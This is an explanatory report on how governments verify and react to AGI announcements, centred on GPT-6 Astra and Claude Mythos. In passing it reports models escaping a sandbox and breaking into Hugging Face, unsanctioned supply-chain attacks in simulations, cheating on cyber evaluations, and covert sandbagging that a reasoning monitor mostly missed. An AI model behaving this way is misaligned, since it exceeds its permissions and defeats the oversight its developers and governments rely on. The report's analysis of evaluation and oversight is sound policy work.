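# How governments respond to an AGI announcement: emergency meetings, legal triggers and public fear

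## What an AGI announcement is and who in government has to act on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. An AGI announcement is a public claim, by someone with inside knowledge, that a developer has built such a system or is about to. On 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman, president of the American company OpenAI, told reporters that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI (Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026).

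A government that hears such news has to find out whether the claim is true, call the right people together, work out which laws apply and decide whether to restrict the model, all at once, while other governments react and a worried public watches. There is now some evidence from AI and several older technologies about whether public fear speeds up this work and whether it makes the resulting policy better or worse.

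### Three definitions and one awkward model

A widely quoted definition comes from OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *The OpenAI Mission*, an early post by Brockman and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever, uses nearly the same words. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* defines AGI more loosely, as systems "generally smarter than humans".

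A third family of definitions requires AI to match the full range of human cognitive abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides general intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, adapts the tests that psychologists give to people, and combines the results into a score on which 100% means AGI.

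The first two definitions are hard to turn into a measurement. In *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026), Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, said that "economically valuable" depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the charter builds a value judgement into the threshold. "Generally smarter" is no easier to measure, and Johnson asked which humans it refers to, what the system must be smarter at, and using what tools.

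A single model could meet one definition of AGI and fail another because of a weakness in memory. On the ten-domain scale, *A Definition of AGI* gives OpenAI's GPT-4 27% and its successor GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory storage a particular weakness. A later model with the same weakness might retain nothing between sessions but write notes to a file and read them back. With good enough notes, it might do most paid work better than the people who do it today, and so meet the charter's definition. It would still fail the ten-domain test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge AGI claims, explains that this family of definitions requires parity in every domain, so strength in one domain cannot make up for a weakness in another.

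Brockman in effect took a side on this case in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, when he called it a detail whether a system's memory sits inside the model or on a scratchpad. He thinks what matters is whether the system learns from its user and adapts. That position is defensible, but it settles the question by choosing a definition.

Researchers also disagree about whether AGI already exists. Musser recalls in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared in 2023 that it did, because the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, still rejects the label, arguing that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet first. The disagreement arises partly because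 people confuse how broad a system's abilities are with how good it is at them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

This disagreement over terms has practical consequences for officials. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), a group at Google DeepMind, warn that the lack of a clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI contributes to subjective claims and "risks hindering responsible governance". They propose a framework, also based on human cognitive abilities, but in March 2026 Burnell and Kelly were still inviting outside researchers to build the tests for it (*Measuring progress toward AGI*).

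### What people said in September 2026

OpenAI did not formally declare that it had built AGI. Its launch text, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, calls Astra "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world". Brockman made the AGI claim as a personal opinion: "For me personally, I do think we're there", as quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026). He left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified. He suggested that people looking back in a few years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. In the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch, he was less specific and said it might be the previous model or the next one. He closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", which Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, and several other reporters used in their headlines.

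When reporters asked whether OpenAI was declaring AGI, Brockman said the term was no longer a contractual trigger and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had included a clause under which declaring AGI would limit Microsoft's access to OpenAI's later technology. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, was pushing to remove the clause and had considered walking away from the deal. OpenAI staff had also argued over whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress might make it harder to declare AGI later.

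So for some years declaring AGI had consequences, and a wealthy partner had strong reason to contest a premature declaration. By September 2026 neither was true. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term that a company can use at no risk to itself. Even on a less cynical view, a claim is less informative when making it carries no risk.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made a similar point that week, calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast that Sources announced in *Trailer* for 1 September, two days before the launch. He had already called it "a very sloppy term" in a January 2025 interview, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*.

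Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media within days that "AGI has arrived". He had already declared AGI once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents, as TechSpot noted in *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The title suggests a commercial motive. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that Astra was trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, with 400,000 more to come.

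Nobody attached a test or a standard of proof to any of these claims. Brockman pointed to a high score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". TechRepublic noted that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark for economically valuable work. GDPval is closer than any puzzle to the charter's definition of AGI. The omission does not show that Astra would have scored badly, but it does mean that a government that wanted to check the claim on 3 September first had to decide what OpenAI was claiming.

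### Four kinds of news, and the terms needed to read them

Four terms recur in news of this kind. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten. For example, 10^25 operations is ten million billion billion. A processor count, like the one for Astra, is not enough to work out this total, because it also depends on how fast the processors ran and for how long. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and a system card is the document in which the developer reports the results and describes the model's safeguards. Astra's system card, for instance, includes the finding that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's (Android Authority, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

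News that reaches a ministry under the heading "AGI" may be any of four things, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

A company's AGI claim is evidence of what its leaders believe, or would like customers and investors to believe. They know more about the model than anyone outside the company, but they also have the most to gain. The less quotable details of an announcement are often more useful, such as a release date, a list of who gets access, or an admission about risk. OpenAI's statement that Astra had reached the "critical" cybersecurity level in its own safety framework was far more specific than its remark about AGI, and it gave officials something they could act on. According to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), that level means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step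 human guidance.

An insider's warning comes from an employee, contractor or outside tester who has seen something the company has not made public. It is evidence that something exists or that people inside the company are worried, and its value depends on what the person saw firsthand. Its great advantage is that it can reach a government early. Brockman recalls that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022 and that staff knew from their first conversations with it that it would change the world. OpenAI released it in March 2023, so for about half a year a government could have learned what was coming only through a warning from inside. However, outsiders can seldom check such a warning without the company's help.

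A test result is evidence of how a system performed on one test under particular conditions, and those conditions can affect the score enormously. According to TechRepublic, Nvidia reached 100% on the public set of ARC-AGI-3 in August 2026 by adding memory and tools to an existing model, Claude Opus 5, whose baseline was roughly 30%. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales says the benchmark covers only one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt to new problems, and doubts that a single test for AGI will ever exist. Such results are still the best evidence a government has, provided someone asks who ran the test and with what equipment.

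An incident is evidence that a model did something outside the laboratory's plan. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an event is harder to dismiss than a test score because no one staged it, but it is also harder to interpret. Brockman stressed the creative things the AI did to get out, while his Stratechery interviewer thought the sandbox had never been properly tested. Both can be right, and anyone deciding whether to regulate the model or the company's security needs to know how much each factor contributed. Neither explanation does much to show that the models are general, since a system could be dangerous at breaking into networks and hopeless at most other work.

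### Who receives the news

No government has a ministry for AGI. The news goes to bodies with other main tasks, and they fall into four groups.

| Task | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | AI Security Institute | AI Office of the European Commission |
| Trade and exports | Bureau of Industry and Security | Export Control Joint Unit | National licensing authorities, under common EU rules |
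| Finance | Treasury; Federal Reserve | HM Treasury; Bank of England | National finance ministries; European Central Bank |
| Intelligence and cyber defence | Office of the Director of National Intelligence; National Security Agency | GCHQ, with its National Cyber Security Centre | National services; EU Intelligence and Situation Centre |

In the United States, the first two bodies are both part of the Commerce Department. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and cannot stop a release. The Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls and can require a company to get a licence before providing a technology to foreign customers. Brockman told reporters that the government had reviewed Astra before release and requested no changes. Constantin points out that this review was also voluntary and that its framework expressly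 disclaims preclearance, so the lack of objections was not an approval.

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also works by agreement with developers. It can tell ministers what a model does but cannot order a company to withhold it. The National Cyber Security Centre advises companies and public bodies on defending their networks, so it is the natural body to receive news like OpenAI's "critical" rating.

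The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal authority of the three testing bodies. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, the Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and impose fines. But Constantin notes that the power to evaluate starts only once a model is on the market. On the day of an announcement, the Office may therefore have less to examine than an American or British tester with a voluntary agreement.

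Finance ministries and central banks have a narrower interest, mainly in falling share prices and attacks on banks. Intelligence services know things that the testers don't, especially about foreign laboratories that have signed no agreements. The EU is weakest in intelligence because its Intelligence and Situation Centre depends largely on what member states choose to share.

These bodies have already had some practice, mostly on news that was not an AGI claim at all:

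- November 2022 to March 2023: OpenAI releases ChatGPT and then GPT-4.
- January 2025: the Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model, and American technology shares fall.
- April 2026: Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview becomes the first model to beat a small simulated network at Britain's AI Security Institute.
- June 2026: the US Commerce Department uses export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.
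- September 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman speaks of "the AGI era".
- November 2026: Anthropic publishes AI-found results on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

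## Checking whether the claim is true

A government can check an AGI claim in four steps. Officials obtain the system card and access to the model, then identify which dangerous abilities the developer is claiming. They have outsiders repeat the most important tests, then report to ministers and say how sure they are. This process can be slow. A government tester took almost three months to publish evidence on the most serious claim about GPT-6 Astra.

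### The documents and the model

Officials who followed OpenAI closely had 27 days' notice before Astra's launch that it might have "critical" cyber capabilities, but they had no comparable warning of the AGI claim. On 7 August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out such capabilities in a forthcoming model. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. The launch and the system card followed two days later.

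System cards can change after publication. OpenAI edited the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on three dates in September, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured test. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a Fortune reporter compared archived copies of the launch post and found five altered results there too. Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often a model makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch, while engineers are still finalizing the model version and the grading. That may well explain most of the changes, but an official who quotes a figure to a minister should keep a dated copy of the page.

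Even a stable card may lack the details an outsider needs to repeat a test. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy looked up the hallucination test in Astra's card and could not find even the number of questions.

So officials need the model as well, and it matters which version they get. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, so a tester who uses it may measure its refusals rather than its abilities. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions on practical laboratory knowledge, with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but counting every refusal as correct, which OpenAI did to get an upper bound, raised the score to 90%. Whether Astra beat the expert baseline therefore depends on how the tester treats refusals. A "helpful-only" version, which developers train not to refuse, removes most of this uncertainty. OpenAI used one for its most serious biology tests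 and gave one to SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk.

Officials should also ask how much computing power testers let the model use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the usual limits changes the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. OpenAI describes its own results as a lower bound because better prompting or longer runs might reveal more ability.

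### Why particular abilities matter more than the label

OpenAI rates its models on each ability separately. It rated Astra "critical" in cybersecurity, "high" in biology and chemistry, and below "high" in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Officials can act on each of these ratings, but the term AGI is too general to tell them what to do. The cybersecurity rating matters to whoever defends government networks, the biology and chemistry rating matters to health and biosecurity agencies, and the self-improvement rating bears on how soon an even stronger model might arrive.

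AISI works in the same way. Its task is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes research on more than 30 frontier systems in areas including cyber, chemistry and biology.

The ratings are not equally firm, and officials should ask what evidence supports each one. Astra's "high" in biology is a precaution. The model passed OpenAI's indicative threshold on three of four tests, but the company suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to be informative. The self-improvement rating depends partly on a test made from 41 real bugs in OpenAI's own experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below the company's threshold for "high".

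Governments still have reasons to want a verdict on whether a system is AGI. A list of dangerous abilities includes only those someone has already thought of, and a system that can learn almost any job may be good at something nobody tested. The effects on employment and tax revenue also depend more on the breadth of a system's abilities than on any one skill. And if no public body offers a judgement, ministers will have to answer questions about the company's. These are good reasons to track how general AI systems are becoming, but weaker reasons to want a yes or no, because officials would still need to know what the system can do before choosing a response.

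### Why Astra has two scores on one test

Brockman's main evidence for AGI was Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out both the rules and the goal of each game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that presents the game to the model and passes its moves back, and the model itself was the same both times.

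A game takes many moves, so the harness sends the model a series of requests. The model reasons before it answers each one, and most of that reasoning is hidden from the tester. ARC Prize's standard harness does not preserve the hidden reasoning between requests. The model carries forward only the notes it wrote, so it can lose a half-tested theory about the game that it did not write down. The second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the hidden reasoning and condenses the conversation when it grows long.

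Astra's score depended more on keeping its reasoning than on how much reasoning it did. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% in the adapter, far above its score in the standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter runs were also more than three times as fast.

Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter score measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. The higher score is more relevant to an official worried about what a customer or an attacker could achieve because, as The Next Web points out, any developer can use the same features.

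Models' scores are comparable only if the models used the same harness. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, but Sol used the standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still about eight times Sol's score. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for the older GPT-5.5.

ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and in the adapter Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. The foundation still declined to call it AGI. When it launched the test, it had warned that a top score would not prove a system was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world mostly lacks.

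Astra did less well on broader tests. The Next Web reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gave it 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same as Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's score improved on long knowledge-work tasks but fell by about as much on a benchmark weighted by economic value. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, so the lower score gives little support to the idea that Astra reached AGI when Sol had not.

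### Formal ways of settling the question

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, assessed Astra against tests of general intelligence proposed from Alan Turing's imitation game onward. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) includes Nils Nilsson's employment test, which asks whether a machine can do paid human jobs, and a list of ten very different tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would accept eight successes as strong evidence of generality. The Society found evidence on several dimensions of intelligence, but nobody had tested Astra directly on others. It could cite only results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game. It concluded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

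The Society also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Within days of the AGI claim, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had generated the proposed proof, and OpenAI had used Astra to help formalise and verify it. The announced model may not be the company's strongest, so officials should also ask about any stronger model.

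If AGI means matching every human cognitive ability, the claim is much easier to refute than to confirm. Confirming it would mean testing every one of those abilities, but one clear failure is enough to reject it, and finding one might take only an afternoon. Toby Walsh told Information Age he was confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra cannot.

A scored definition avoids some of this difficulty. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, gives each of its ten domains a weight of 10%, so a model with full marks in nine of them and none in long-term memory storage would score 90%. Officials would learn how far the model had come and what it still lacked. But the equal weights are a choice, and they make hearing count as much as reasoning. The harness problem would also apply, because a tester who let the model keep notes in a file might record a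 much higher memory score than one who did not.

Another approach is to leave the decision to a panel. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed the claim. The main attraction of this model for governments is that it took the final decision away from a company with a financial interest in it. However, the announcement named neither the panel's members nor the test they would apply. The panel now seems to have lost its purpose, given Brockman's remark in September 2026 that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger. A government that wanted its own panel would have to agree on a definition of AGI first, or the experts would spend their time arguing about it.

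### Outside tests of the "critical" rating

OpenAI's cyber rating is easier to check because the company defined it in writing. A model qualifies as "critical" if it can exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI acknowledged that some of its evidence was weak. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of these flaws in training. It therefore built a version of the test from flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39% on this version and Sol scored 5.5%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In another trial, the company's experts had Astra attack a hardened web browser without any advice from them. After 29 hours, Astra broke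 into a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it broke into the official release.

The security company Irregular, which tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI, was more cautious. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This raises some doubt about the rating, which depends on hardened targets. OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened", or OpenAI's set-up, which let Astra run up to 64 subordinate agents at once, may explain the gap. An official reading both accounts on launch day could have been confident that Astra was a large jump in ability, but less confident in the rating.

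There was one reason to lean towards believing OpenAI. A "critical" rating obliged it to add safeguards, and the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it did so. A frightening rating may also be good advertising, but this one held up the company's own product, which the AGI claim did not.

Support from a government tester came on 1 December, 89 days after the launch. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted weakness. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, while Sol never did. The conditions favoured the models, because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew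 through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI still regards the results as support for OpenAI's rating.

Much of the time such a test takes goes into preparation. Constantin reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, but tested GPT-6.2 Astra on it in four days. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, had expected the test to remain useful for a lot longer. Two models now pass it every time, so it can no longer show which of them is stronger. AISI will need to have a harder test ready before the next announcement if it wants to answer quickly.

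Outsiders can also find things that a developer's tests miss. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model, meaning roughly the most likely to do what users intend and stay within its permissions. In one OpenAI test, Astra never attacked a forbidden target, while Sol did about half the time. On 28 September, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tests covered different situations, so both findings may be correct, but a ministry that relied on the system card alone would have seen only OpenAI's reassuring result.

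### A check that took three days

Experts and officials dealt much faster with a different AI announcement that autumn. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published AI-found results on lattice cryptography, including a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. The urgent question was whether the attack broke ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the new American cryptographic standards meant to resist quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that it did not, though the group expected the attack to improve. On 3 December, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issues the standards, said it remained confident in them.

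Several things made this quicker. The evidence was written mathematics, so cryptographers could examine it without access to the model that had produced it. A computer had already checked the proofs, so the reviewers could concentrate on what the results meant. Their question was narrow and concerned published standards, and NIST was the obvious body to answer it officially. The panel's assessment is dated November, which suggests that its members had seen the papers before publication.

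An AGI claim has almost none of these advantages. The evidence is how a system behaves on the company's computers, and that behaviour changes with the harness, the safeguards and the budget. No public body is responsible for deciding what AGI means. Governments could still borrow parts of the method by fixing the questions in advance, naming the reviewers and arranging early access. That would work better for a cyber rating than for AGI, because the rating already has a written threshold.

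### How much a positive result is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that officials give such a claim a 10% chance of being true before they test it. Their test detects 90% of true claims but also wrongly confirms 20% of false ones.

Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 would be true and 900 false. The test would be positive for 90 of the true claims and 180 of the false ones. A claim that tests positive therefore has a 90 in 270, or 33%, chance of being true, though many people would guess nearer 90%. The chance is this low because false claims outnumber true ones nine to one, so even a 20% false-alarm rate produces twice as many false positives as true ones.

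A second, independent test with the same accuracy would be positive for 81 of the 90 remaining true claims (90%) and 36 of the 180 remaining false ones (20%). If both tests are positive, the probability that the claim is true rises to 81 in 117, or 69%. This is why it helps to have outsiders repeat the key tests.

The probability rises to 69% only if the two tests' errors are independent. Suppose instead that the second test also passes 60% of the false claims that passed the first. Then 108 false claims pass both tests instead of 36, and the probability is only 43%. If the second test makes exactly the same errors as the first, the probability stays at 33%.

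In practice, errors in different tests of an AI model are seldom independent. Outside testers usually get the model from the developer, often in the same version and for a short time. If the answers to a public test were in the training data, everyone who uses that test will get the same inflated score. Models also cheat, so two testers may both count a shortcut as a success. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

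Testers can also all miss a real ability, for example if they set the same low limit on computing. A model might also hide what it can do. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, but OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly. Officials therefore learn more from a second test with different questions, a different harness and a different tester than from repeating the first test several times.

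The report to ministers should state these weaknesses clearly. AISI's contribution to Astra's system card is a good example. AISI estimated how hard a mathematics problem Astra could solve without writing out its reasoning, and warned that the estimate might be too high if Astra had seen the problems in training. It also said that its time was limited and that it had not finished testing Astra as an agent. It found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but made no claim about whether Astra would succeed. A ministry could write a first report in this form within a day or two, giving a rough probability for each dangerous ability and the date when it expects better evidence.

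## Calling an emergency meeting

Once officials have a first report, they have to decide who else needs to hear it and how soon. The best-documented case concerned hacking and came five months before Brockman's AGI claim. On Tuesday 7 April 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large American banks to the Treasury to discuss Claude Mythos Preview, a new AI model from Anthropic. Regulators in Canada, Britain, Asia and the euro area soon began discussing the same model, so the governments' responses can be compared.

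### The meeting at the Treasury

According to Anthropic, Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser, so the company kept the model from the public and gave it first to organisations that could repair widely used software. Quartz reports 12 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations with access. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the launch partners.

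Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) names five chief executives the officials summoned: Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Regulators class all five banks as systemically important, meaning trouble at one could spread through the financial system. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, which already had the model, could not attend.

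The officials could arrange the meeting quickly because many of the bankers were already in Washington for a board meeting of the Financial Services Forum, a lobby group for the largest banks. They were at a dinner early that week when the call came, according to OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic’s Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks*. The bankers met on the day the restricted release began. Anthropic had briefed senior government officials before the release, as Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports, and it was in talks with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks, and with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

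Bessent and Powell wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to take precautions. According to PYMNTS's *Bessent Warns of Threat of AI-Powered Bank Account Hacks*, they told the banks to take Mythos seriously and to use it to find holes in their own defences. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reported that fear of an outage in the systems banks use to send each other money had helped draw Bessent into the subject.

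Some of Bloomberg's sources took the participation of Powell, the central bank chair, as a sign that the concern was about the financial system. Anthropic was fighting the Trump administration in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, so a warning from Bessent alone might have looked like part of that dispute.

The Treasury and the Federal Reserve could order little through the meeting. They do not supervise AI developers, so they could not use the meeting to restrict Mythos or give the banks access to it. The Federal Reserve can make a bank fix weak security, but it does so through its examiners, one bank at a time. The government did not force Anthropic to withdraw any models until June, when it used export controls.

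Within days, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Bank of America were testing Mythos internally, according to The Star's *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk* (2026). CIO Dive reported that Morgan Stanley was also working with the model on its defences. All four banks had attended the Treasury meeting. Their use of Mythos is the best evidence that the meeting had an effect, though banks with large security teams might have sought access anyway.

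Dimon's public view changed more slowly. On JPMorgan's April earnings call, he said Mythos created additional vulnerabilities but his bank was "very well protected", according to Constellation Research's *JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs on Anthropic's Mythos, AI cyber risks*. American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'* pointed out that by May he had shifted to calling the model "very high risk". He said this at an Anthropic event, where he also praised the company for giving people time to prepare.

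American regulators joined a broader discussion on 27 April, at a Treasury roundtable with banks, insurers, asset managers and technology firms. The US Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026) shows that the roundtable was the third in an existing series, so Mythos did not prompt it. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, did discuss the model there, telling participants that banks of all sizes were worried about getting access to it (Bowman, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, 2026). The Federal Reserve was still considering how to supervise such tools. On 17 April it and two other bank regulators had revised their guidance on the risks of financial models, but only to clarify that the guidance did not cover generative AI.

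### The same model in other countries

Canada moved almost as fast as the United States, using a group that already existed. The Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group, whose members include the largest banks, the owner of the Toronto Stock Exchange, the finance ministry and the bank regulator, met on Friday 10 April with the central bank as chair. Executives shared information, and a person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the discussions did not concern any active or imminent threat. The regulator said it planned no short-term changes to its guidelines. A week later the finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called Mythos a "test case" for how governments prepare for new technologies, while the central bank's governor, Tiff Macklem, said nobody yet knew its full implications, as Lord (2026) reported.

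The Bank of England also used an existing body, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group. Its members include the chief executives of Britain's eight largest banks, two insurers, four providers of financial infrastructure, the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) quotes the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, as saying that Anthropic may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open". But when the group met on 22 April, it concluded that the sector was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The next day the Bank and UK Finance, the industry's trade body, urged firms to strengthen their defences with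 AI, according to Davidson's *BoE Pushes Banks To Combat Anthropic Mythos-Type AI Risk* (2026).

On 15 May the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement. They judged that frontier models were already better than a skilled human practitioner at cyber tasks, and they told firms to fix weaknesses faster and check their suppliers. The statement ends with a note that it was "not intended to introduce new expectations".

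The European Central Bank (ECB) acted more slowly and asked for more. It called banks in on 25 May, according to ActuIA's *AI & Banks*. On 7 July Claudia Buch, who chairs its supervisory board, wrote to the chief executives of the banks it supervises directly. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), required each bank to submit an action plan by 31 October, with named responsibilities, resources and a timetable. Euro-area banks still had no access to the restricted models (Cyprus Mail, *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats*, 2026), so they had to plan their defences without being able to test the models.

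| Place | First reported meeting with banks | Days after 7 April | New demand on banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 April | 0 | None announced |
| Canada | 10 April | 3 | None; guidelines unchanged |
| Britain | 22 April | 15 | None; authorities restated existing rules |
| Euro area | 25 May | 48 | Action plan by 31 October |

The ECB was the slowest of the four to act, but it made the firmest demand. This is partly because it supervises the large banks itself and could rely on an EU law about digital resilience in finance. Because of the delay, the plans were not due until almost seven months after the Treasury meeting, and by then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with a "critical" cyber rating.

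In April, South Korea's financial regulator responded by calling an emergency meeting, Singapore's urged banks to fix weaknesses, and Australian authorities said they expected lenders to be vigilant, according to Asia Insurance Post. By 24 April, regulators in India, Japan and Hong Kong were also talking to banks, Regulation Asia reported, and a few days later Taiwan's regulator told banks to prepare. On 23 July, the heads of 11 central banks and monetary authorities in East Asia and the Pacific discussed AI threats at their annual meeting, according to Central Banking's *Asia-Pacific central banks say AI risks require ‘vigilance, agility’* (2026).

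Cyber agencies could reach far more organisations than any meeting could. Agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore published guidance on frontier AI, and Buch attached a list of this guidance to her letter. One British notice was about a "patch wave", in which AI finds so many flaws that software makers release fixes faster than their customers can install them.

### What the person calling the meeting has to decide

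A short guest list makes for a quick and frank meeting. Bessent and Powell invited a handful of people who could each direct a very large security budget, and met them within days at most. But a bank's chief executive cannot repair a browser or inspect a supplier's code. At the wider roundtable on 27 April, firms complained that vendors adopted AI tools without telling them, and that they had little control over their suppliers' suppliers. Solving those problems requires technology companies to attend. The British and Canadian groups also included payment or market operators and a cyber agency, which matters if the main fear is a payments outage. A convener can get both speed and wider expertise by calling a small group on the first day and a larger one within the week.

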